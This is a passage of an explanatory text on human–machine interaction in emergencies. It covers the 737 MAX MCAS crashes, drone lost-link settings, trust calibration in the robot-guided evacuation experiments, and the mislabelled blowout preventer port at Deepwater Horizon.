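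On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with one sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than the other. MCAS moved the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered it each time, but not fully towards the end, and all 189 people aboard died. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight had a similar fault, and 157 people died. That crew did switch off power to the stabiliser motor, but the aircraft was already badly out of trim, and the pilots had to keep pulling back to hold it level. The flight data suggest that somebody later turned the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

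The crews' training for the new aircraft had not covered MCAS, the function that was counteracting their inputs. The final report from the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), states that pilots were not told about MCAS and that references to it had been removed. Boeing had also rejected an indicator light for the system. One of Boeing's design aims was to keep conversion training at "Level B", which pilots can complete without a simulator.

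Boeing tested how pilots would respond if MCAS acted when it should not, but its simulator tests reproduced only the stabiliser's movement. The company assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and act immediately. The real sensor fault also shook the captain's control column and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude. AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019) adds that guidance from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), allowed such assumptions without clearly explaining how to account for several alerts at once. The crews "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed," said Robert Sumwalt, the chairman of the NTSB.

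A crew could survive the fault without knowing about MCAS. The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, with a different crew. Those pilots noticed that the aircraft kept trimming itself nose down, cut the power to the trim motor and flew on by hand. The captain briefly switched the power back on, saw the problem return and cut it again. They improvised well, but the other two crews who faced the fault did not manage to do the same. A designer who leaves a function out of the training is relying on every crew to improvise as well as these pilots did.

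### When the link drops

A remote machine can also surprise its operator by following its preset instructions. If it loses contact with the operator, it automatically switches to its lost-link behaviour, which is usually to stop, hover, return to its starting point or continue the mission. Each of these is dangerous in some places.

| Behaviour | Reasonable when | Dangerous when |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Someone can fetch the robot | It blocks the only way in, or nobody can reach it |
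| Hover | The air is clear and the signal will probably return | A helicopter is approaching, or the battery is low |
| Return | The way back is clear and the starting point is still safe | Other aircraft, trees or cables lie in between |
| Continue | The route is short and nobody else is using the area | Someone may need to call the mission off |

A ground robot that stops can be lost, even though stopping seems the safest choice. The teams at the World Trade Center lost a robot when its radio signal dropped out, and Quince remained on the third floor of its reactor building after its cable failed. A robot that can back up along its path until the signal returns has a better chance of getting out, unless the floor behind it has collapsed.

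After Harvey, Adams and colleagues wrote that a rapid climb, or "park in the trees", might be safer for a drone than returning home, a popular setting because it sounds like what a sensible pilot would do. They warned that crewed aircraft were flying at 50 to 400 feet, the same heights that drones use. A drone flying home could hit a helicopter and kill its crew, which would be worse than wrecking the drone in a tree.

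At Kilauea, Adams and colleagues flew three drones from the same spot at 61, 121 and 300 metres to limit the pilots' time near a fissure giving off gas. If the highest drone had lost its link and returned automatically, it would have had to descend through the other two drones' altitudes to land. A drone also needs accurate positioning and heading data to return home. Cloud and power lines can interfere with satellite positioning or the compass, and drones sometimes fly off as a result.

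A drone that continues its mission after losing contact has the advantage of staying on a path that other crews may know about. But Manzini and colleagues report that squads at Hurricane Ian often had to pause their flights for crewed aircraft, which they could not have done with a drone that was out of contact. After Hurricane Michael, a squad avoided a collision only because it could still order its drone to change altitude.

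No manufacturer can choose the right response to a lost signal for every site in advance. The crew should choose it before each launch, with the person coordinating the aircraft, and say it aloud so that everyone knows. A novice should also see the response once in a safe place, with the controller switched off on purpose. Otherwise they may see the drone turn round, assume that it has gone wrong and try to override it as soon as the signal comes back.

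### Three laws of responsible robotics

Murphy and Woods dealt with these problems in 2009, in three laws that they offered as a replacement for Isaac Asimov's. Asimov's fictional robots had to avoid harming people, obey orders and protect themselves, in that order of priority. This requires robots to make moral judgements that real ones cannot make. Murphy and Woods put most of the duty on the people who build and use robots. In paraphrase, their laws are:

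1. People may not deploy a robot unless the robot and its human team together meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.
2. A robot must respond to people in a way that suits their roles.
3. A robot must have enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as it can also pass control smoothly to others, consistent with the first two laws.

The first law covers lost-link behaviour. Designers can't predict when a signal will drop, but they know it will at some point, so they have no excuse for failing to plan for it. Under the second law, a robot should not obey everyone equally. An order that makes sense from the operator may need a different response when it comes from a stranger.

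The third law matters most when something unexpected happens. Many robots for bomb squads and soldiers rely entirely on the operator to protect them, and the operator has to work with a poor screen and a time delay. Murphy and Woods liken this to an astronaut on another planet who has to ask mission control for permission to duck. But self-protection sometimes has to give way. In *Want responsible robotics?* (2009), Woods gives the example of a robot that should not drive off a ledge "unless a human needs the robot to drive off the ledge." At that point, control has to pass smoothly to the right person.

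Woods and Sarter had already described the opposite, a "bumpy" transfer. If ice builds up on one wing, the pilots may not notice, because the autopilot corrects for the uneven lift without alerting them. When it reaches the limit of what it can do, they have to take over an aircraft that is already hard to control, without knowing why. A human co-pilot would have mentioned early on that the aircraft was becoming difficult to hold.

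Taken literally, the first law would have kept many useful robots out of disasters, because prototypes and hurriedly modified machines rarely meet the highest standards. A commander can reasonably accept a lower standard when only the robot is at risk. The third law is easier to accept, but it is harder to test because it does not define "smooth". Counting the seconds a person needs to take over is one way to measure it.

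### A budget of seconds

Let N be the time the operator takes to notice that something is wrong, U the time to understand it, A the time to act, and H the time from the start of the problem until harm becomes unavoidable. The operator can prevent the harm only if

N + U + A < H

Suppose a drone is drifting at 8 metres per second towards a power line 80 metres away. The operator has 10 seconds to act. The figures in the table are invented.

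| Situation | Notice | Understand | Act | Total | Time until harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practised pilot | 2 s | 2 s | 1 s | 5 s | 10 s |
| Novice | 4 s | 9 s | 3 s | 16 s | 10 s |
| Novice with a clear message | 1 s | 4 s | 3 s | 8 s | 10 s |
| Novice, drone stops and hovers | 4 s | 9 s | 3 s | 16 s | 10 min |

With a clear message, the novice barely saves the drone in time. If the drone instead stops and hovers automatically, the novice can respond as slowly as before and still have minutes to spare. Designers usually find it easier to give people more time than to make them faster. An aircraft that cannot hover lacks this option, so its crew depends much more on early warning.

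Two 737 MAX cases give figures for how long pilots take to respond. On the Ethiopian flight, the first automatic movement lasted nine seconds, and NTSB data show that the captain began to trim against it about three seconds after it ended, or about 12 seconds after it began. The captain may have reacted sooner by pulling on the control column. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also describes a test in which a Boeing pilot took about ten seconds to respond, with a result rated "catastrophic".

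Two cases are too few for an average, and neither involved a robot. But both people were professional pilots already at the controls, while an operator in a disaster may be looking at a map or talking to a firefighter when the trouble starts. A designer without better measurements should therefore treat ten seconds as optimistic for a novice, and time some novices before relying on any figure.

The Ethiopian flight also shows that A can be much longer than the time it takes to press a switch. The crew had identified a suitable remedy but still had to recover from the position the fault had left them in. The same could happen to an operator who takes over when a robot is halfway up a staircase.

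At Hurricane Ian, the crews had the rest of the flight, if not the rest of the day, to respond, but they still lost their pictures because they did not notice the camera angle in time.

### Settings that people can see

The most useful change would be to show active limits where the operator is already looking. If a limit stops the machine from carrying out an order, the screen should show the limit's name, its value and where to change it. The Kilauea pilot would then have found the cause in seconds. At Ian, the software could have compared the camera's angle with the one the mission required and shown the mismatch before the drone flew the whole route.

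Machines should also announce when they change mode and why. "Returning home, signal lost" is more useful to a novice than the mode's name. Woods and Sarter add that a display should show what will happen next as well as the current state. A line on the map showing the drone's intended route home would do this, if the display can still calculate the route without a signal.

Starting from safe defaults each time would prevent one crew from inheriting another's settings. The safe default for altitude is presumably the ordinary legal limit, which would also have stopped the drone at Kilauea. But the limit would have been the same on every flight, so the crew could have put it on a checklist. Recording should be on by default, because unwanted video does little harm and a mission can fail without the footage.

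Teams should install updates well before the disaster season and then freeze the software until the response is over. This works only if manufacturers let teams postpone updates, including normally mandatory ones. A freeze can also leave a known fault in place. If an update fixes something dangerous, a team can install it on one drone, test that drone away from people, and keep the others on the old version until the test succeeds. According to Murphy, the Kilauea crew similarly tried its new gas sensor in benign conditions.

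### More alerts, less attention

The obvious objection is that every message takes attention from an operator who has none to spare. Woods and Sarter acknowledge that when a situation becomes more unusual or moves faster, people have more to watch and discuss, and a badly designed machine adds to their work just then. They mention warnings so loud and badly timed that the crew's first concern is to silence them.

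The MAX accidents support the objection but also suggest an answer. The crews had plenty of alerts, but none identified the system that was moving the nose. A single message giving the cause would have helped the crews more than several describing its effects. Designers can therefore often improve feedback by replacing alerts instead of adding more.

Much of the useful information also doesn't need an alarm. The display can show the altitude limit next to the current altitude, and the crew can check the lost-link setting before launch, when it has attention to spare. Woods and Sarter want displays that a person can take in at a glance, as pilots do with a moving map.

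They recommend feedback that grows stronger in stages when trouble builds slowly. A simple alarm with a fixed threshold tends to sound too early or too late, and crews would soon ignore a tone that sounds whenever the automation is working. They leave open how a designer should decide when a machine is having trouble, but suggest testing prototypes with crews to find out. For emergency robots, those crews should include people who have had only an hour's lesson and are busy with something else when the message appears.

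## Relying on the machine too much or too little

A clear message on the screen helps only if the operator makes a sensible decision about whether to rely on the machine. Untrained operators have to make this decision about a machine they may have first seen that morning. They can accept a wrong answer or ignore a right one, and either mistake can lead to deaths.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is a state of mind, whereas reliance is what a person does, such as following a robot's directions or leaving its self-driving switched on. John Lee and Katrina See defined trust in 2004 as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when they are uncertain and vulnerable. Wagner, Robinette and Howard quote this definition in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (2018) but prefer to call trust a belief that the other party will act to reduce one's risk.

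People who say they trust a machine usually choose to use it. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, asked people to find their way out of simulated mazes with or without a guide robot, and found a correlation of 0.745 between saying they trusted the robot and choosing to use it. But people also rely on machines they distrust. When a quick exit earned a bonus, many players said they had lost trust in a bad guide but kept following it because they thought it was better than no guide. Wagner and colleagues also describe a study in which a robot asked people to let it into a locked dormitory. Of the 15 people who recognised that it might be carrying a bomb, 13 let it in.

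Trust calibration means matching a person's reliance on a machine to how reliable the machine is in the current situation. To check calibration, a commander should watch what operators do, because a crew may say that it trusts the robot and still use it at the wrong moments.

### When to rely on the machine

An operator should rely on the machine when its expected loss in this situation is lower than their own. Expected loss is the probability of each kind of mistake multiplied by the harm it would cause, summed over all kinds of mistake. The earlier test for handing over the driving counted all mistakes equally, but this one allows some to be more harmful than others.

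Suppose a robot is searching voids in a collapsed building, and software marks possible victims in the camera picture. One void in ten contains a victim. Missing a victim costs 100 units, and sending rescuers to an empty void costs 5. In clear air, the detector misses 10% of victims and raises a false alarm in 10% of empty voids, so its expected loss per void is

0.1 × 0.10 × 100 + 0.9 × 0.10 × 5 = 1.45

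The table gives the same calculation for the operator and for smoke, again with invented figures.

| | Victims missed | False alarms | Expected loss per void |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, clear air | 10% | 10% | 1.45 |
| Operator, clear air | 25% | 5% | 2.73 |
| Detector, smoke | 60% | 20% | 6.90 |
| Operator, smoke | 40% | 10% | 4.45 |

The operator should rely on the detector in clear air and on their own eyes in smoke. If four in five voids have clear air, the detector's average loss is 2.54 and the operator's is 3.07, so anyone who knew only the averages would use the detector everywhere. Using the detector only in clear air would reduce the average loss to 2.05. A single accuracy figure in a brochure is not much use to a novice, who needs to know where the machine works badly.

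The operator could also send rescuers to any void that either the software or the operator picks out. If their mistakes were independent, together they would miss only 24% of victims in smoke, and the loss would fall to 3.66. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because smoke that hides a victim from the software often hides the victim from the operator too.

An exhausted operator may also miss so many victims that the detector becomes the better choice even in smoke.

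### Why a few good runs prove little

To apply the rule, the operator needs to know how often the machine fails. Most people judge this from their own experience, and after a short lesson that might be only five runs, all successful.

Let p be the machine's true chance of success. Someone who knows nothing about it could start by treating every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After n successes in a row, the probability that the true value is below p is then p^(n+1). Setting this to 5% gives a lower bound that the operator can be 95% sure of:

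p = 0.05^(1/(n+1))

For five successes, this is 0.05^(1/6), or about 61%. A machine that fails one time in three would complete five runs without a failure about 13% of the time, so five straight successes are weak evidence that a machine is reliable.

| Successes in a row | 95% lower bound on reliability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 22% |
| 5 | 61% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 20 | 87% |
| 59 | 95% |

Engineers often plan tests without a prior. They find the smallest number of straight successes, n, that a machine with only 95% reliability would have at most a 5% chance of achieving. This requires 0.95^n ≤ 0.05, which gives 59 successes, compared with 58 under the uniform prior. If the machine fails once, the test needs 93 trials in total. Showing 99% reliability takes 299 successes without a failure.

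These formulas use the number of trials, not the hours of use. At ten minutes each, 59 searches take almost ten hours, while a guide robot that has stood in a lobby for a year without a fire has had no trials. Autoland's single landing in a real emergency, by itself, gives a lower bound of only 22% on its reliability, so a passenger deciding whether to press the button has to rely on the maker's tests and the regulator's approval.

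An operator can likewise start with much better information if someone else has already run the trials and recorded the conditions. The calculation assumes that the system is as likely to succeed in each trial as in the emergency, and that the trials are independent. The detector in the example could easily build up a long record of success in clear air and still miss 60% of victims in smoke. The operator also learns less from five runs down the same corridor than from five runs in different buildings.

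The operator must also be able to recognise a failure. In pilot studies for the maze experiment, Robinette and colleagues tried a robot that searched everywhere except where the exit was. Some participants followed it for more than 15 minutes, so they would have thought the run was going well for most of that time.

By the same arithmetic, a novice's strong reaction to an early failure looks reasonable. With a uniform prior, expected reliability is 67% after a single success and 33% after a single failure. After 59 successes, one failure lowers the estimate only from about 98% to 97%.

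### The fire alarm at Georgia Tech

The best-known experiment on overreliance seems to show people completely ignoring a robot's early failure. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette, Alan Wagner and three colleagues staged a fire for volunteers who did not know the study's real purpose. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes how they did it.

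A brightly coloured robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", controlled by a hidden researcher, led each volunteer to a conference room. Half of the 26 people in the main experiment saw it enter the wrong room and drive in a circle twice on the way. While the volunteers filled in a survey and read a magazine article with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm.

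When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, which was now lit up in red and pointing its arms to an exit at the back of the building. All 26 followed the robot rather than leaving through the doorway they had come in by, which was marked with exit signs.

The reliability formula also applies to people. In one small experiment, all 13 participants followed a robot they had just seen fail. The formula gives 95% confidence that at least 81% of similar people would do so in the same set-up, so luck is not a good explanation for the result.

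The researchers also tried other failures with a few more people. In some runs the robot stopped moving on the way to the room, and an experimenter told the volunteer that it had broken down. In others it directed people during the alarm to a dark room blocked by furniture, and most of them did not leave by the safe way they had come in. Wagner and colleagues later combined the results for all 42 volunteers. All 13 who had seen no failure followed the robot, and 27 of the 29 who had seen one "followed or stood by" it. The main experiment accounts for 13 of those 27, which leaves 14 out of 16 in the extra runs. "Stood by" is a generous category, because a person who waits next to a robot in a smoky hallway may be undecided.

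### Why did they follow it?

The volunteers may not have believed in the fire. Some later dismissed the risk as part of the experiment, and others saw and smelled the smoke without feeling in immediate danger. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* (2016) lists other possibilities the researchers raised: people may have been polite, young students may be especially trusting of technology, or the volunteers may have thought they had to follow the robot to complete the study. The last is a serious objection because the researchers had asked them to follow the same robot a few minutes earlier, and nobody had told them to stop.

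Politeness and obedience don't seem to fully explain why people followed the robot, because people began to question it when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself. Someone who was only being polite would have had little reason to change then. But some people still went towards the blocked room, so these motives could explain part of the result.

Georgia Tech Research Institute suggests that the robot had become an authority figure. This is plausible for a machine with an official-looking label that lights up when the alarm sounds, and people might well follow a stranger in a high-visibility vest too. Following the robot was also less foolish than it sounds, because the smoke was in the hallway the volunteers had come through, and a robot that gets lost on the way to a meeting room could still be able to find the exits. Following it to the dark room is much harder to defend.

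Wagner and colleagues offer another explanation, which has more serious consequences for designers. Many of the volunteers did not notice the exit sign and concentrated almost entirely on the robot. If they saw only one way out, they never weighed the robot's record against an alternative, and the experiment is better evidence about attention than about trust. Afterwards, 81% agreed that following the robot meant they had trusted it, but the researchers think the volunteers inferred this from their own behavior.

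An earlier simulation gives this explanation some support. In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015), people followed a robot through a virtual office on their own computers, then had 30 seconds to escape from a fire. When the robot had led them efficiently to the meeting room, 71% followed it out, compared with 24% when it had taken a detour. The screen clearly showed another exit sign, and across the whole study 85% of those who did not follow the robot went to that exit. People used an alternative they could easily see, although they also had no smoke to deal with.

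These participants were evacuees who could not control the robot, whereas operators can usually stop the machine and expect to supervise it. The result therefore applies less to an operator driving with a joystick than to one who receives advice, such as a suggested route or a damage grade, and has to accept or reject it. Distance may also matter, since most emergency operators see their robot only on a screen. Wagner and colleagues cite an experiment in which people threw books in the trash when a robot in the room told them to, but not when the robot gave the instruction over video.

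### Later alarms

The basic finding has held up. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (2023), Nayyar, Paik and colleagues set off a smoke alarm without warning during an experiment with 112 people. About 95% followed a robot to a distant, less familiar exit. This is good evidence that people will follow a guide robot, but not that they will follow one they have just seen fail.

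A staged fire has to be convincing without being dangerous, and an ethics board has to approve it. Partly for this reason, researchers began to build virtual ones, as *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) describes. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* reports a virtual-reality replication of an earlier physical evacuation. The researchers registered their plan in advance and found that people's choice of exit, evacuation time and trust in the robot closely matched those in the real building. The poor agreement between the 2015 simulation and the 2016 fire may therefore have come from using an ordinary screen. To test this, researchers would have to repeat the replication with a robot that fails first.

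Other people can matter more than the robot. Wagner, in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, describes an online experiment in which a robot led participants all the way to an exit, sometimes while a crowd ran the other way:

| | No crowd | Crowd going the other way |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier mistake | 75% followed | 45% followed |
| Earlier mistake | 60% followed | Under 12% followed |

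When several robots each pointed the way to the next, at most 27% of people followed. Wagner also cites another group's experiment in which a physical robot persuaded only about 12% of evacuees. People therefore don't always follow robots blindly. Someone alone in an unfamiliar building may follow one readily, but most people in an office full of colleagues might ignore it.

### Too little trust

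A reliable robot is no help if nobody uses it, and Murphy says she has seen managers hesitate to deploy robots in abnormal situations. She argues that if the mission is identical, the surroundings are similar and the operators are trained, rested and working in good conditions, a failure should be no more likely than on an ordinary day. Her argument for relying on the robot uses the resemblance assumption again. It is sound, but few emergencies meet her conditions, as her own account of exhausted crews shows. A cautious manager may therefore be right to worry about the crew, even if the robot is as reliable as usual.

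People who seem to distrust a machine are sometimes impatient instead, and impatience can be rational. The rescuers at the World Trade Center who walked away from slow robots had other ways to search, and the expected loss from using a robot should include the harm from every minute spent waiting for it.

Organisations can also distrust a whole class of machines, as the German nuclear responders do with autonomous ones. Chiou and colleagues attribute this to caution about anything that nobody has evaluated systematically. The responders have a good case, because it takes many trials to show 95% reliability. But the rule compares the loss under automation with the loss under manual control, and human operators make mistakes too, as the trainees in that exercise found. An organisation that demands proof that automation is reliable should measure its own operators in the same way.

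Chiou and colleagues suggest introducing autonomy gradually, through variable autonomy, and expect this to make autonomy more acceptable. Gradual introduction would also provide the missing trials, since a team could let the robot drive itself in every exercise, count the failures, and have a substantial record within a few years.

Designers of evacuation robots face a direct conflict between preventing too much reliance and preventing too little. People can be dangerously slow to leave a building, and Wagner notes that some were still at their desks six hours into the 1993 World Trade Center evacuation. He therefore wants guide robots to be authoritative, but he also says that nobody should deploy one until its developer has shown that it will do no harm. Taken strictly, this standard may keep such robots out of buildings for a long time, because showing even 99% reliability would take 299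 realistic evacuations without a failure. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) warns of overtrust and proposes robots that give no directions and keep out of evacuees' way. This prevents people from trusting a robot's directions too much, but it also deprives disoriented people of a guide that might have helped them.

### Explanations

Explaining the machine's behaviour seems likely to help people trust it the right amount. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2020), Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues tested this with 238 online participants. A simulated robot first led each participant in a figure eight around office cubicles. Then an emergency began, a countdown started, and a crowd ran to the left while the robot pointed to the right. The robot displayed one of four messages, and the researchers compared the results with an earlier experiment in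 which it had displayed none.

| Reason the robot gave for following it | Share who followed |
|---|---|
| No message | 12% |
| A request to follow, with no reason | 22% |
| It is a robot | 25% |
| It is an emergency robot | 32% |
| It knows the closest exit | 44% |

Only the last two increases over no message were statistically significant. But the exits were equally far away, so the most persuasive message gave people no good reason to choose the robot's exit.

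In a second test, Nayyar and colleagues compared a short message about the closest exit with a long one about the robot's camera and knowledge of the building. The long message did not persuade more people, and it added about 7.5 seconds to the evacuation. Human emergency staff already train to avoid conversation because of such delays.

Apologies had a similar effect in the 2015 simulation when the robot gave them during the fire. Robinette and colleagues found that an apology or a promise to do better then brought the number of followers back to about the level for a robot that had made no mistake. The same kind of message had no significant effect right after the robot's detour. Telling participants "This exit is closer" during the fire also worked, although the exit was not closer and participants did not try to check.

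The messages in these experiments made people rely on the robot more without making the robot more reliable, so they worked as persuasion. A calibrating message would make people follow the robot more often when it is right and less often when it is wrong. To test this, researchers could block the robot's exit in half of the runs and see whether its explanation helps people notice that the exit is blocked.

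Greater transparency does not necessarily prevent over-reliance, even without time pressure. *Who Should I Believe?* (2025) examined how people decide when a home healthcare robot contradicts a person's memory. Many participants who suspected a malfunction or outside interference were still likely to follow the robot's recommendation, whether it communicated with low or high transparency. The paper suggests that accepting an answer is easier than questioning it.

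### Showing people a failure, or telling them about one

An instructor can let trainees see the machine fail, but the evidence for this is mixed. An earlier failure reduced the share of people who followed the robot from 71% to 24% in the on-screen test and had no visible effect in the smoky hallway. Errors during the emergency did make people question the robot, so a demonstration probably works best when it closely resembles the real job. To teach the limits of a victim detector, an instructor could fill a training room with theatrical smoke and let the software miss a mannequin. Trainees should also see it succeed in clear air, or they may stop using it.

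Telling people about a fault is quicker, but it may not stop them from relying on the machine. In the one fairly direct test, some of the Georgia Tech volunteers followed the robot after an experimenter had told them it was broken, though they had no instructions about what to do instead and the robot was working again when they saw it. A warning that names the condition and the alternative, such as "In smoke, search by eye," seems likely to work better than a general warning that the machine makes mistakes, but the evacuation experiments did not compare the two.

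### Displayed confidence and deciding first

The 2016 paper concluded that robots in dangerous situations must either work perfectly or "clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning", as quoted in The Christian Science Monitor. A confidence display applies this idea by degrees. If the detector's confidence dropped from 90% to 40% when the robot entered smoke, the operator would know to look for themselves.

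The evacuation experiments did not test such a display, and it might not help, for two reasons. The figure has to be accurate in smoke too, and software trained on clear pictures can report high confidence when it misreads unclear ones. The operator also has to compare the figure with their own accuracy, which a novice does not know. Anyone can read a warning such as "Not tested in smoke" at a glance, and it may be more useful than a percentage.

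Designers can also hide the machine's answer until the operator has entered their own. In the search example, this would ensure that somebody had looked at each void before the software marked it. Participants in the 2017 mazes had to choose before each round whether to use the robot, and their trust fell sharply after it failed. Asking them to choose may have made no difference, however, because people also became much less likely to follow the robot in the 2015 simulation, where the researchers did not ask them to choose in advance.

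### With seconds to spare

A short message is the only one of these remedies that researchers have shown to change people's behaviour during a countdown, but it can push them towards a bad exit as easily as a good one. Designers should therefore use a message only when the machine's data strongly support it, and should include what the person should do.

Most of the other work has to happen before the emergency. The team can decide where it will use the machine, practise handling a machine failure in realistic conditions, and label the controller with when to stop relying on it. An operator who has half a minute for each void has time to make a judgement before seeing the machine's, but someone standing in a smoky corridor does not.

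The machine could also stop giving advice in conditions that nobody has tested. The operator wouldn't have to do anything, and would see a problem at the moment of decision, which was the only thing that deterred people from relying on the Georgia Tech robot. But withholding advice can make results worse if the operator is even less reliable than the machine. The team should therefore measure how well tired people search in smoke before deciding when the detector switches off.

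## Instructions and drawings that can be used under pressure

A label on a controller or control panel helps only if it is accurate. In spring 2010, skilled professional pilots of underwater vehicles in the Gulf of Mexico tried to shut off a blown-out oil well through a port that led to the wrong part of the shutoff equipment. They could not have learned where the port led by practicing more with the vehicles.

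On 20 April, oil and gas rose up the Macondo well and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that BP was leasing from Transocean. Eleven people died. The rig sank two days later, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days.

### The blowout preventer

A blowout preventer is a stack of heavy valves on top of a well. The one at Macondo was 53 feet tall and stood on the seabed, 5,000 feet down. Drill pipe ran through the middle of it, and the stack had several ways of closing around the pipe or cutting through it. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014) describes the parts:

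| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| Two annular preventers | Squeeze a rubber ring around the pipe, or close an open hole |
| Blind shear ram | Cuts the pipe and seals the well |
| Casing shear ram | Cuts thicker pipe but does not seal |
| Upper and middle pipe rams | Seal around the pipe against pressure from below |
| Lower pipe ram, used as a "test ram" | Holds pressure from above only, so it cannot stop a blowout |

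The blind shear ram matters most in an emergency. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) compares it to a massive pair of metal scissors.

The rig's crew normally operated the preventer from control panels, through cables and a hydraulic line. The explosions and fire probably destroyed the cables, so the remaining way to close it was with a remotely operated vehicle. The pilot uses the vehicle to plug a fitting called a hot stab into a port on the outside of the preventer and pump in fluid, which closes a ram directly.

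### The port that led to the wrong ram

The vehicles started work at about 6 p.m. on 21 April. *Stopping the Spill*, a draft staff paper from the presidential commission on the disaster, cites testimony that BP had held them back for about 20 hours. BP feared that closing the well might force oil sideways into the rock. The burning rig also made it dangerous to bring ships close.

The first attempts did not stop the flow, but for a while nobody knew this. On 23 April a Coast Guard admiral announced that the preventer appeared to have worked, though she gave no guarantee. Managers from the companies agreed not to disturb it. By mid-afternoon the vehicles had found oil leaking from the broken pipe that had led up to the rig. Work on the preventer resumed on 25 April.

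One of the ports was supposed to close a pipe ram. In December 2004, at BP's request, Transocean had turned the lowest pipe ram into the test ram, which saves time in routine pressure tests. According to BP's *Deepwater Horizon Accident Investigation Report* (2010), the response team knew about this conversion, so they assumed that the "pipe ram" label on the vehicle panel meant the middle ram. But the port still fed the lowest ram, and the drawings of the hydraulic system did not show this.

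The team interpreted the ambiguous label sensibly, but people who knew less about the machine might have asked which pipe ram it referred to.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling gave two figures for the lost time. Its *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) states that crews spent two days trying to close a pipe ram when they were working the test ram, a mistake they discovered on 3 May. Its staff paper states that a Transocean representative took "nearly ten days" to realise that the plumbing was different. The figures are compatible if the first counts only the misdirected attempts and the second also counts the days around them.

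Harry Thierens, who led BP's work on the preventer, wrote in his notes that he had "lost all faith in this BOP stack plumbing." This loss of trust was a further harm from the error, since anyone who finds one wrong drawing has to doubt the others. On 12 May, Representative Joe Barton told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Inquiry into the Deepwater Horizon Gulf Coast Oil Spill* (2010) about mislabelled components and diagrams that "didn't depict the actual equipment."

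### Would the right drawing have saved the well?

Knowing about the error sooner probably would not have stopped the oil by itself. The crews knew about it when they tried the pipe rams again on 5 May, and the oil kept flowing. A pipe ram seals only the space around the drill pipe, so oil can still come up inside it. BP's investigators also thought the middle ram might already have been closed, because the pressure rose suddenly when the vehicles pumped fluid into it.

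Even so, the delay did harm. According to the commission's staff, oil, gas and sand kept wearing away the preventer's parts, making it harder to close.

The pilots also had problems that no drawing would have solved. Some pumps failed, and the rest delivered an estimated 4 to 8 gallons a minute, too little to build up pressure against a leak in the circuit that closed the blind shear ram. Transocean had made a further modification in 2010 so that one vehicle port closed the blind shear ram, the locks that hold rams shut, and some smaller valves. The leak was in the lock circuit, and a pilot who did not know that the circuits were joined could easily have blamed the pump or the ram.

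The pilots also could not directly see whether a ram had moved, though measuring the fluid pumped can indicate this indirectly. A pipe ram normally takes 28 gallons to close, which takes three and a half to seven minutes to pump at those rates. Weeks later, engineers preparing to kill the well sent fluid to the upper pipe ram and measured only 1.5 gallons, so they concluded that it was already shut. In a memo on testing preventers, BP (2010) suggested counting the gallons a vehicle pumps, but noted that it was unclear which vehicles could do so.

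A gallon counter would not have exposed the wrong connection, however. The test ram was the same kind of ram installed upside down, so it would presumably have taken about the same amount of fluid. Operators need the drawing to identify what has closed, because the count only confirms that something has.

Someone could have settled the question before the preventer went into the sea by plugging in the hot stab on deck and watching which ram moved. It is unclear whether anyone did. The National Commission states that the crew had tested the hot stab function before installation, but BP found no sign of such a test in the daily reports it reviewed. Even if the crew did test it, they may have checked only that a ram closed, not that it was the right one.

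### The deadman and its hidden faults

The preventer also had an automatic function, which engineers call the deadman, that was supposed to work without a pilot. It closes the blind shear ram when the preventer loses electrical power, communication and hydraulic pressure from the rig at the same time.

The stack had two control pods, one blue and one yellow, and either could carry out the deadman sequence alone. Each pod had a 27-volt battery to open the valves that released the fluid and two 9-volt batteries to run its two small computers.

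The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found wiring faults in both pods. In the blue pod, missing or disconnected wires probably caused a false signal that the rig's power and communications had been lost. The pod then checked repeatedly for a loss of hydraulic pressure until its large battery ran down. Engineers measured 7.61 volts on the battery after the accident, and BP's tests indicated that the sequence needed at least about 15.

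In the yellow pod, the fault was in the wiring of a crucial valve. The valve had two electrical coils so that one could open it if the other failed, but someone had connected the wires wrongly. If both coils had received power, their magnetic fields would have cancelled each other out and the valve would have stayed shut. It opened only because one of the 9-volt batteries was flat, which left one coil without power.

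The Board concluded that the deadman fired on 20 April. The blades met a pipe that had buckled to one side, cut it only partly and failed to seal the well. The crew had sealed the well with a pipe ram minutes earlier, but the blades punctured the pipe and let the oil out again. BP's investigators thought in 2010 that the deadman had failed and that a vehicle triggered the blades on 22 April by cutting a rod. The Board's account is better supported and draws on later tests, including some on a similar valve that the Board deliberately miswired.

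Either way, the pilots who arrived on 21 April did not know whether the most important ram was open, closed or stuck halfway. A rig crew could check the batteries' charge only before lowering the preventer to the seabed.

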